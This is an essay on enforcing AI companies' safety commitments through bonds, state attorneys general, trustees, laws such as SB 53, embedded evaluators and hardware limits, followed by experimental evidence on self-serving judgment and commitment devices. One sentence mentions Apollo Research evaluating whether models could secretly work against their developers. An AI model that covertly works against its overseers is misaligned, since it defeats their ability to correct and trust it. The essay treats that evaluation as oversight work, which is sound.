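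The first revision rule lets the chief executive change the test at once. The second lets a weaker test apply only to later models. The third requires approval from an outside reviewer who has no stake in the company and takes a month to decide. Like the disinterested judge in the earlier example, the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of good reasons and 10 per cent of bad ones.

| Revision rule | Expected loss if the reason is good | Expected loss if the reason is bad | Average if both are equally likely |
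|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive decides | $0 | $2,000m | $1,000m |
| Change applies only to later models | $800m | $0 | $400m |
| Outside reviewer decides | $170m | $200m | $185m |

The $170 million is $100 million for the month's wait plus $70 million for a 10 per cent chance of losing the other seven months. With these figures, the reviewer is the best choice if between about 24 and 91 per cent of the company's reasons are good. Below that range, every change should wait for later models, and above it the chief executive should decide. A company that is confident of being above 91 per cent should remember that it would also feel confident if it were rationalizing.

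The reviewer's independence matters a great deal. If the reviewer accepted 60 per cent of bad reasons, as the interested company did in the earlier example, the average loss would rise to $685 million, and delaying the change without a reviewer would be better. But the table overstates the benefit of delay, because the bad test would still apply to the next model. Delay helps in the long run only if someone uses the time to expose the mistake.

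### Whether a race makes the exception permanent

The main objection is that in a race, some rival is almost always close behind and arguably less careful, so a company could invoke an exception for that situation whenever it wanted. The promise would bind the company only when it had a comfortable lead and therefore the least to lose by pausing.

The objection is largely right about clauses as loose as Karnofsky's. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has five rivals and that at any time each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being both close and careless. The chance that at least one rival qualifies is then 67 per cent, and with ten rivals it is 89 per cent. A narrower condition is met less often. If the rival must already have released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of having done so, the exception is available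 only 23 per cent of the time. OpenAI's clause is narrow in this way, although the company itself decides which safeguards are comparable.

Narrowing what the exception permits is harder. Several developers might keep their safeguards at 8 on a ten-point scale, each promising to stay above any rival whose conduct it uses as an excuse. If one careless company then releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 3, all the others could go down to 4. OpenAI's further condition, that the overall risk mustn't meaningfully increase, should prevent some of this. But each developer could truthfully claim that its own reduction added little risk, even if the reductions together added a lot.

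Developers may also know too little about one another to apply such a clause honestly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It cites the company's pause in September 2026, which it says came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI has started to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, hoping to establish a shared measure of progress. If its rivals did the same, outsiders could better judge a claim that one of them was close, but perplexity would not show how careful that rival was.

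Supporters of exceptions reply that a company can't use METR's version quietly, because it has to tell its own staff and the authorities that its actions aren't safe. Some employees might resign, and officials would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned them. A company that would gain only a few weeks by continuing might decide to pause instead. Anthropic's version is easier to invoke, because the company explains its comparison with rivals in a long report it publishes anyway. Anthropic has at least promised to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when it thinks they add little to the risks from everyone else's.

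This deterrent probably weakens with use. The first company to declare that its work is no longer safe would make headlines, but the fifth might not. Karnofsky came to expect that even the first declaration would alarm nobody. A strong deterrent also tempts a company to avoid declaring anything. It can decide that its model hasn't reached the threshold, in which case it needs no exception, or it can revise the rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Requiring a declaration therefore works only if revising the rule is at least as hard as invoking the exception, and if someone other than the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

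## The case for enforcement by outsiders

People who favour outside enforcement would give outsiders control over more than the decision about the threshold. They think a promise binds only if somebody else can impose serious consequences for breaking it. A company that writes its own exceptions and sets its own notice periods controls how hard it is to back out, and it can make backing out easier when the promise starts to harm its interests.

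### Hostages and parliaments

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up an option can help a person by changing how others treat her. He noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. He also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

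Oliver Williamson applied the idea to ordinary business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier that could make a part cheaply by building a plant useful to only one customer will hesitate, because the customer could cancel once the plant is built. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a hostage, meaning something the customer loses if it cancels, and both then gain from the cheaper part. But the supplier might invent a breach to keep the hostage. Williamson argued that a king who loves two daughters equally, and has to send one as a hostage, should send the ugly one, because she secures his promise just as well and the other side is less tempted to keep her.

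Before 1688, lenders had little protection if an English king decided not to repay them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Glorious Revolution changed this by strengthening Parliament's control of money and weakening the king's hold over the courts. Because the Crown could no longer break its promises so easily, it could borrow far more. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest on new loans fell from about 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

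Other scholars dispute how much of this the new institutions explain. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) that interest rates stayed high for decades and moved largely with wars. David Stasavage, in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), gave much of the credit to the lenders' political allies in Parliament. If he is right, an enforcer needs its own reason to act as well as the power.

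### How large a bond would have to be

Money is the simplest thing a developer can put at risk. Under a 1977 US law, a coal company must post a bond before it starts surface mining, and gets it back after restoring the land. An AI developer could likewise deposit money, or pay an insurer to guarantee the sum, and lose it if an outside body found that the developer had broken its safety commitments.

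A bond deters a breach if its value, multiplied by the chance that the breach is detected and the bond forfeited, exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by releasing a model too early. The bond would have to exceed $20 billion if the developer had a 50 per cent chance of losing it, and $100 billion if the chance were only 10 per cent.

Mistaken forfeitures make bonds expensive even for companies that keep their promises. If such a company has a 5 per cent risk of losing $20 billion, the promise costs it $1 billion on average. The same risk weakens the deterrent. Breaking the promise now raises the chance of forfeiture to 50 per cent from 5 per cent rather than from zero, so the bond has to exceed about $22 billion. Whoever receives the money should have no say in whether the company forfeits it, because they would have a motive to find a breach.

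OpenAI could probably arrange a guarantee of this size. It was worth $852 billion at the time of a court victory in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. A small competitor couldn't arrange one, so requiring the same bond from every company might protect the largest companies from competition.

Like other penalties, a bond does little against rationalization. A developer that sincerely believes it is following the rules puts the risk of losing the bond at 5 per cent, calculates an expected loss of $1 billion, and goes ahead to gain the $10 billion. It may well forfeit the bond later, but only after it has released the model. To stop the release, an outsider has to rule beforehand on whether the developer is following the rules.

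### The attorneys general and OpenAI's Charter

No AI developer is known to have posted such a bond. But OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and operating in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI made commitments, which California set out in its memorandum and Delaware in a Statement of No Objection.

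Most of the commitments concern control. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission. Under the terms the California Attorney General signed, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

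The memorandum's only sentence on the Charter is the promise to publish it as the company's principles. On a narrow reading, OpenAI complies by keeping the page online. Delaware's version is stronger, because *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the company's use of the Charter's principles among the commitments the department had secured.

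Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But the campaign concluded that the assist clause doesn't legally bind the company, because OpenAI left it out of the company's certificate of incorporation.

OpenAI may also be free to edit the Charter. The memorandum identifies the Charter only by its web address, and it doesn't list changes to the text among the events that require notice to California or the Foundation's written approval. A lawyer for the state could reply that both sides meant the text as it stood in October 2025.

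The attorneys general might do better to rely on the directors' duties. The assist clause appears under the Charter's heading on long-term safety. If deciding whether to apply it counts as a safety issue, the directors must ignore what shareholders would lose, and a state could ask a court to make them consider the question based only on the mission. An order to stop competing would be much harder to win, because the court would have to find that a rival had met the condition and then decide what OpenAI owed that rival, which the Charter leaves to later agreements. The states therefore have grounds to ask OpenAI about the clause but probably can't force it to comply.

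### Committees and trustees

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act sooner than a court. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even one permitted under the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director of the company. The committee could therefore stop a management that had rationalized crossing a threshold, unless the same reasoning had persuaded the committee's members.

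Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee's members are independent enough. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the attorneys general required only one more director to be separate within a year. Part-time directors can hardly check the work of thousands of employees without staff of their own. The Foundation also owned 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold in 15 years. The campaign warns that this could lead the committee to favour speed. A warning from the committee could lower the value of the Foundation's shares.

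The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't have this conflict, because they hold no financial stake in the company. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of its board, so they could then replace directors who ignored the company's safety policy. But Anthropic also wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also have no known duty to enforce any particular promise, so they could accept a bad argument for breaking one and face no penalty.

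### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding promises. He claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by building a for-profit business. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Sam Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. According to the Free Press Journal, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that jurors found any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim.

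The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founding commitments were binding or whether OpenAI had broken them. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had made no binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI also appealed there the same summer, over a separate trade secrets claim.

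Timing would also be a problem for anyone trying to enforce the assist clause. A claim based on the veto over mergers that OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft in 2019 would probably be too late. A claim that OpenAI should have stopped competing in 2026 would be in time, but the claimant would have to show that a rival had met a condition OpenAI never defined. A private claimant would also need a legal right to sue over a promise OpenAI made to the public. California's attorney general already has authority over charities, and state law gives that office ten years to act against people who misuse charitable assets.

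### Laws that make frameworks binding

Since 2025, lawmakers have started to turn the safety frameworks that companies once published voluntarily into legal duties. California did so with SB 53 and New York with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar measure. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and they can show compliance by following a Code of Practice.

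| Measure | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
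| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

These fines are small compared with the bond in the invented example. Even if California caught every breach, a $1 million fine would be one ten-thousandth of a $10 billion gain. A European fine could be much larger, but at 3 per cent of yearly revenue, it would reach $20 billion only for a company with revenue of about $670 billion. European regulators have a stronger threat, because they can restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it from the market. The state laws also make it risky for a company to lie about whether it follows its framework, and executives may care more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

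The most common objection to these laws is that companies write the rules themselves. Under SB 53, a developer must follow its framework but decides most of what the framework requires. A company that promises more therefore risks more fines. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause by publishing an explanation, which it did anyway.

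Anthropic also wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic can loosen the Responsible Scaling Policy without legal consequences.

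Supporters can reply that a duty to follow a weak rule is better than no duty, because a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework and legislators can add minimum standards later. The European rules already go somewhat further. Companies that sign the Code choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to justify those criteria to a regulator and may not proceed when a risk fails to meet them.

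The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force, but it still had some effect. When OpenAI invited outside assessors in November, it presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An enforcer can punish a breach only after finding out about it. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Dario Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (highlighted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). As a remedy, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to inviting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

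NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the first arrangement. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit checking the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

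OpenAI's agreements are narrower. On 16 November it signed up four assessors, each for a limited project. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will study one large training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. They may bear a grudge, but the published terms support their claim, because the assessors have far less access than employees.

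Evaluators can make a penalty more effective. If they raised the chance of detection and forfeiture in the bond example from 50 to 80 per cent, the necessary bond would fall from $20 billion to $12.5 billion. But METR holds no bond and cannot block a model. If its staff found that Anthropic had broken a promise, they could publish the finding and hope that employees, customers or officials reacted.

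### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would let outsiders stop a company. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could block its release or even an internal training run. Evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank examiners do.

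He also wants to slow down AI that improves itself by making developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to build a better one, so that people have time to study it. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Finally, he proposes that officials be able to halt any model that reaches a given level of ability without matching safeguards. This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic had abandoned in February, except that a government would enforce it on every leading developer.

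Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run without showing that disaster was imminent. He contrasts it with the essay OpenAI's leaders published the same day, in which they name no enforcer.

A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress by mid-October was much milder. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, officials could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) warned businesses. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal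 law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

The bill is a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic was prepared to accept as law that autumn. The difference between them may mean that Amodei had changed his mind, or that the company asked Congress for what it thought could pass. If Anthropic now lobbies for the stronger version, critics will have less reason to suspect that the essay was for show.

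The competing FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced with four co-sponsors in July, would go further than Anthropic's draft in one respect. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Others want an outright ban. Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill against superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

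None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would normally need Trump's signature, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown.

In the meantime, Anthropic is testing a voluntary wait of 14 days, and says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, but also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law can give outsiders some assurance that a delay took place, though it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay again.

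### Removing the option

A company could also make a breach physically difficult, which would matter most when no fine is large enough to deter one. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that AI chips carry a security module that can enforce limits on their use. If the chips needed an outside body's permission for a large training run, a developer that talked itself out of a promise still could not start the run without it.

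A foreclosure commitment permanently gives up an option without special hardware. For example, a developer could sell the computing capacity it would need for a forbidden project and sign a contract that bars it from buying more. Foreclosure commitments and hardware limits don't depend on what a company believes, so they stop one that is rationalizing but would also stop one that had discovered a good reason to proceed. With hardware limits, a thief or hostile government that gained control of the permissions could also shut down much of an industry.

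### Who controls the enforcer

An outside enforcer may have interests too. The California memorandum opens with praise for the jobs OpenAI creates and for its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. Its first term commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California. An attorney general who took the company to court might damage an employer that the state had worked to keep.

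Evaluators depend on the companies even more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who examines them, and Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that was too critical could still lose the next contract.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Governments could appoint AI evaluators in the same way, though few organisations have the necessary skills, and judging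 a model is much harder than measuring pollution.

An enforcer can also be too quick to punish. In 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon, and four months later it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whether or not the suspension was justified, a company in a dispute with the government has reason to fear wrongful forfeiture, as Williamson's king does when choosing which daughter to send as a hostage. Amodei's request for a defined administrative procedure partly addresses this risk. Court review and published reasons would make mistaken orders less likely but would also delay justified ones.

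### Antitrust limits on promises to stop competing

OpenAI's promise also faces a problem under competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal in which one of two leading rivals withdraws from the market is an obvious candidate for a challenge. The companies can't defend it simply by saying it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, rejecting their argument that competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

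OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop building more capable models. The legal problems would start with the agreements it planned to use to settle the details of its help, especially if the rival insisted on a binding promise that OpenAI wouldn't resume development. A merger would have to pass an antitrust review. A court would also be unlikely to enforce an illegal agreement, so neither company could count on holding the other to it.

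Legislation avoids most of this difficulty. If a law orders every developer to wait 90 days, each can comply without an agreement with the others. For narrower cases, the Defense Production Act already lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, though Congress did not write it with AGI in mind. OpenAI could ask officials now whether they would approve an agreement to assist a rival, and on what terms. It would then know whether it could lawfully keep the second half of its promise before a competitor came close to building AGI.

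## Experiments on commitment and self-serving judgment

An early answer on antitrust would be useful partly because people may judge more fairly before they know which answer will benefit them. Researchers can test this by randomly varying when people learn what they stand to gain.

### Reading the case before taking a side

In Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer's *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), pairs of students tried to settle a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes the procedure. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony. They guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. They then had 30 minutes to agree, and legal fees mounted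 as they negotiated. If they failed, the driver had to pay the judge's award of $30,560 and each side owed $25,000 in fees, which together equaled half the amount in dispute.

Some pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before they read the testimony, and the others only after they had read it and recorded their estimates. Among pairs who knew their sides first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The motorcyclist's guess at the award exceeded the driver's by about $18,600 on average in the first group and $6,900 in the second.

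Everyone knew their side by the time they bargained, so the difference must have come from how they had read the case. Students who read it before learning their side could have changed their estimates afterwards, but most don't seem to have done so. The likely reason, according to Autor, is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to distort an unbiased estimate one has already made. If so, even a nonbinding early judgment can limit later bias.

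Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect of timing. Students who knew their side also gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped it, which fully accounted for the lower settlement rate. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful, but that seems too favourable. The effect was in the same direction, but the result gives little reason to expect that changing the order of reading would cut failures from 28 to 6 per cent.

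People who already know their side can also become less biased. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of MBA students and told every student their role at the start. In 23 of the pairs, both students then had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune.

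The sample is small, but the result suggests that an advance decision isn't the only remedy. An AI company could require the team that wants to release a model to write down the best evidence that the model has crossed a threshold. The students had no reason to do the exercise badly, though, whereas a team with a launch date might list only weaknesses it could easily rebut.

Telling people to be fair seems to help less. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. They favoured the side they were working for even though the experimenters had told them to be objective. Engel and Glockner found a similar bias in people playing prosecutors and defence lawyers, even when the participants were strongly motivated to judge accurately.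 The bias came mostly from participants playing down the evidence against their side.

### Advisers and their commissions

A financial adviser is supposed to recommend whatever is best for the client. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen asked participants to recommend one of two investments to somebody else, and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some participants learned which investment carried the commission before they compared the two, while others learned this only after they had compared them and formed an opinion.

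Advisers who knew about the commission from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that earned it than those who learned of it after evaluating the investments. Advisers in both groups could earn the commission by giving advice they thought was bad. But those who had already decided that the other investment was better would have known their advice was bad, whereas those who knew about the commission first could persuade themselves that the investment that earned it was also the better one. The experiment therefore comes close to separating rationalization from plain temptation.

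Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then asked which order people would choose. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023) reports their experiments with more than 9,000 participants. Advisers saw both the commission and the evidence about quality before making a recommendation, but could say which they wanted to see first. About 30 per cent preferred the evidence first, which left them less room to deceive themselves. Over 40 per cent preferred the commission first, even when this cost them something.

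A random draw then decided whether the advisers got the order they had asked for. Seeing the evidence first made advice less self-serving only among people who had wanted to see it first. This result complicates the case for imposing advance commitments on reluctant companies. A law requiring every developer to set its thresholds before testing a model may do little by itself to change the judgment of a developer that would rather know first what a launch is worth. Such a developer would probably need an outside adjudicator too.

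People can also change an early judgment once they know how much money is involved. In *A matter of principle or a matter of money?*, an experiment published in 2026, participants rated how fair a division of tokens was before they knew what the tokens were worth. When they learned the values, those who had earned more raised their ratings. A company that judges a test fair before seeing the results may also change its mind afterwards, so it should record its first judgment and make it hard to replace.

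In Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants chose between a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They tended to decide that the job required whichever quality the man had. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to the hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender. The study was small and concerned prejudice rather than financial interest, but it supports agreeing on what counts as a dangerous result before seeing one.

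### Promises without a penalty

Experiments on promises that rely on conscience alone have had mixed results. In a well-known 2012 paper, researchers claimed that people cheated less on a form if they signed an honesty statement at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The same researchers reported in 2020 that they couldn't replicate the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments.

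Better evidence has since come from *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), in which Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for money. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the rest had no clear effect. The most effective oath nearly halved tax evasion. But players who hid their income knew they were hiding it, so the study provides little evidence about rationalization.

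Psychologists have also studied personal if-then plans, such as "if it is seven o'clock, I will go for a run". In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that such plans helped people reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. A more recent meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects ranging from 0.27 to 0.66. These findings are weak evidence about if-then commitments in AI, because the runner already wants to run and may mainly need help remembering or getting started, whereas a company that has reached its trigger for stopping may badly want to continue.

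### Savings, cigarettes and gyms

In some field trials, people have backed their promises with something they could lose. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until a date or a balance they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried a similar idea with smokers in the same country in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave their savings to charity.

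Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with plain rewards in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*. In the deposit programmes, smokers put down $150 of their own money and got it back, plus $650, if they quit. In the reward programmes, they could earn $800 for quitting without putting down a deposit. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) studied savers in the Philippines who agreed to pay regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them.

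| Trial | What people could lose | Share who accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf, Karlan and Yin | Access to their savings | 28% | After a year, average balances among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group |
| Giné, Karlan and Zinman | Six months' deposits | 11% | Everyone offered the contract was about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test |
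| Halpern and colleagues | $150 deposit | 14% | 10% of those offered a deposit programme quit for six months, against 16% for rewards and 6% for usual care |
| John | A penalty they chose themselves | 27% | Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted |

Commitment devices can change behaviour. If the contract in the smoking trial had no effect on the smokers who refused it, it would have raised the signers' chance of passing by about 30 percentage points. At a surprise test after a year, when nobody had money at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were still more likely to pass than those who had not.

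But most people turned these devices down, and many of those who accepted one failed anyway. About two-thirds of the smokers who signed lost their deposits. John thinks many of her savers chose penalties too small to overcome their temptation, so they paid the fine and still failed to save. Savers who seemed fully aware of their weakness were less likely to sign up, perhaps because they could see that the penalty wouldn't be enough to make them save. An AI developer that chooses its own penalty could make the same mistake, and it also has a motive to keep the penalty small.

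Accepting a commitment also does not prove that someone understands her own problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would penalise them for going too seldom. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half of those who accepted also took a contract that penalised them for going too often, which makes little sense for someone trying to exercise more. Some probably found it hard to judge what the offer was worth, or wanted to please whoever made it.

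All of these trials deal with temptation. A urine test or a bank balance leaves almost nothing to argue about, so the smokers had little chance to rationalize their way out of the penalty. The trials show that people often keep commitments with clear conditions and real consequences, though many still break them. They offer much less support for a promise as soft and vague as the assist clause.

### When the earlier decision is the mistake

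An earlier decision can also distort judgment. Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to give $10 million of a company's research money to one of two divisions. He then told them how the division had done and gave them another $20 million to divide between the two.

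Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it an average of $13.1 million of the new money, while those whose choice had done well gave it $9.2 million. Students who took over after a different manager's choice had failed gave that division $9.4 million. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues reviewed several decades of such research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and also found that people put more into a failing course of action when they are responsible for the original decision.

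Critics of firm commitments can cite this evidence, since the people who wrote a safety rule may keep defending it after it stops working. But a company that has spent billions of dollars developing a model is in much the same position as Staw's students, because its investment gives it a reason to continue. Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). One that worked was a simple stopping rule, which meant setting a minimum target in advance and agreeing to change course if the project missed it.

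A stopping rule can also make people give up too soon. Chip Heath showed in 1995 that people often set a budget for a project and stop when they reach it, even if spending a little more would clearly pay off. They base the decision on what they have already spent, when it should depend on what more money would achieve. Developers should therefore tie their stopping rules to evidence of danger rather than to proxies such as the time or computing power a project has used.

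Staw's experiment also supports having someone else make the later decision, because the students who inherited a failure didn't put extra money into it. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found a similar pattern in 132 California banks, which they followed for nine years in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). The banks set aside more for bad loans, and wrote off more of them, after senior managers left. The new managers may have been more honest about the losses, but they also had an incentive to declare them early and blame their predecessors.

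### From students to boards

In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, a $10,000 difference in the settlement changed a student's pay by one dollar. Larger stakes might make people think harder, but that wouldn't necessarily make them fairer. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that people often get wrong. The students took 40 per cent longer and did barely any better. These problems involved ordinary errors of reasoning, and the students were paid for accuracy. A company that profits from a particular conclusion may put the extra thought into defending it.

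Experience doesn't seem to remove self-serving bias either. Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases are biased towards their clients, though lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so the role may not have caused the bias.

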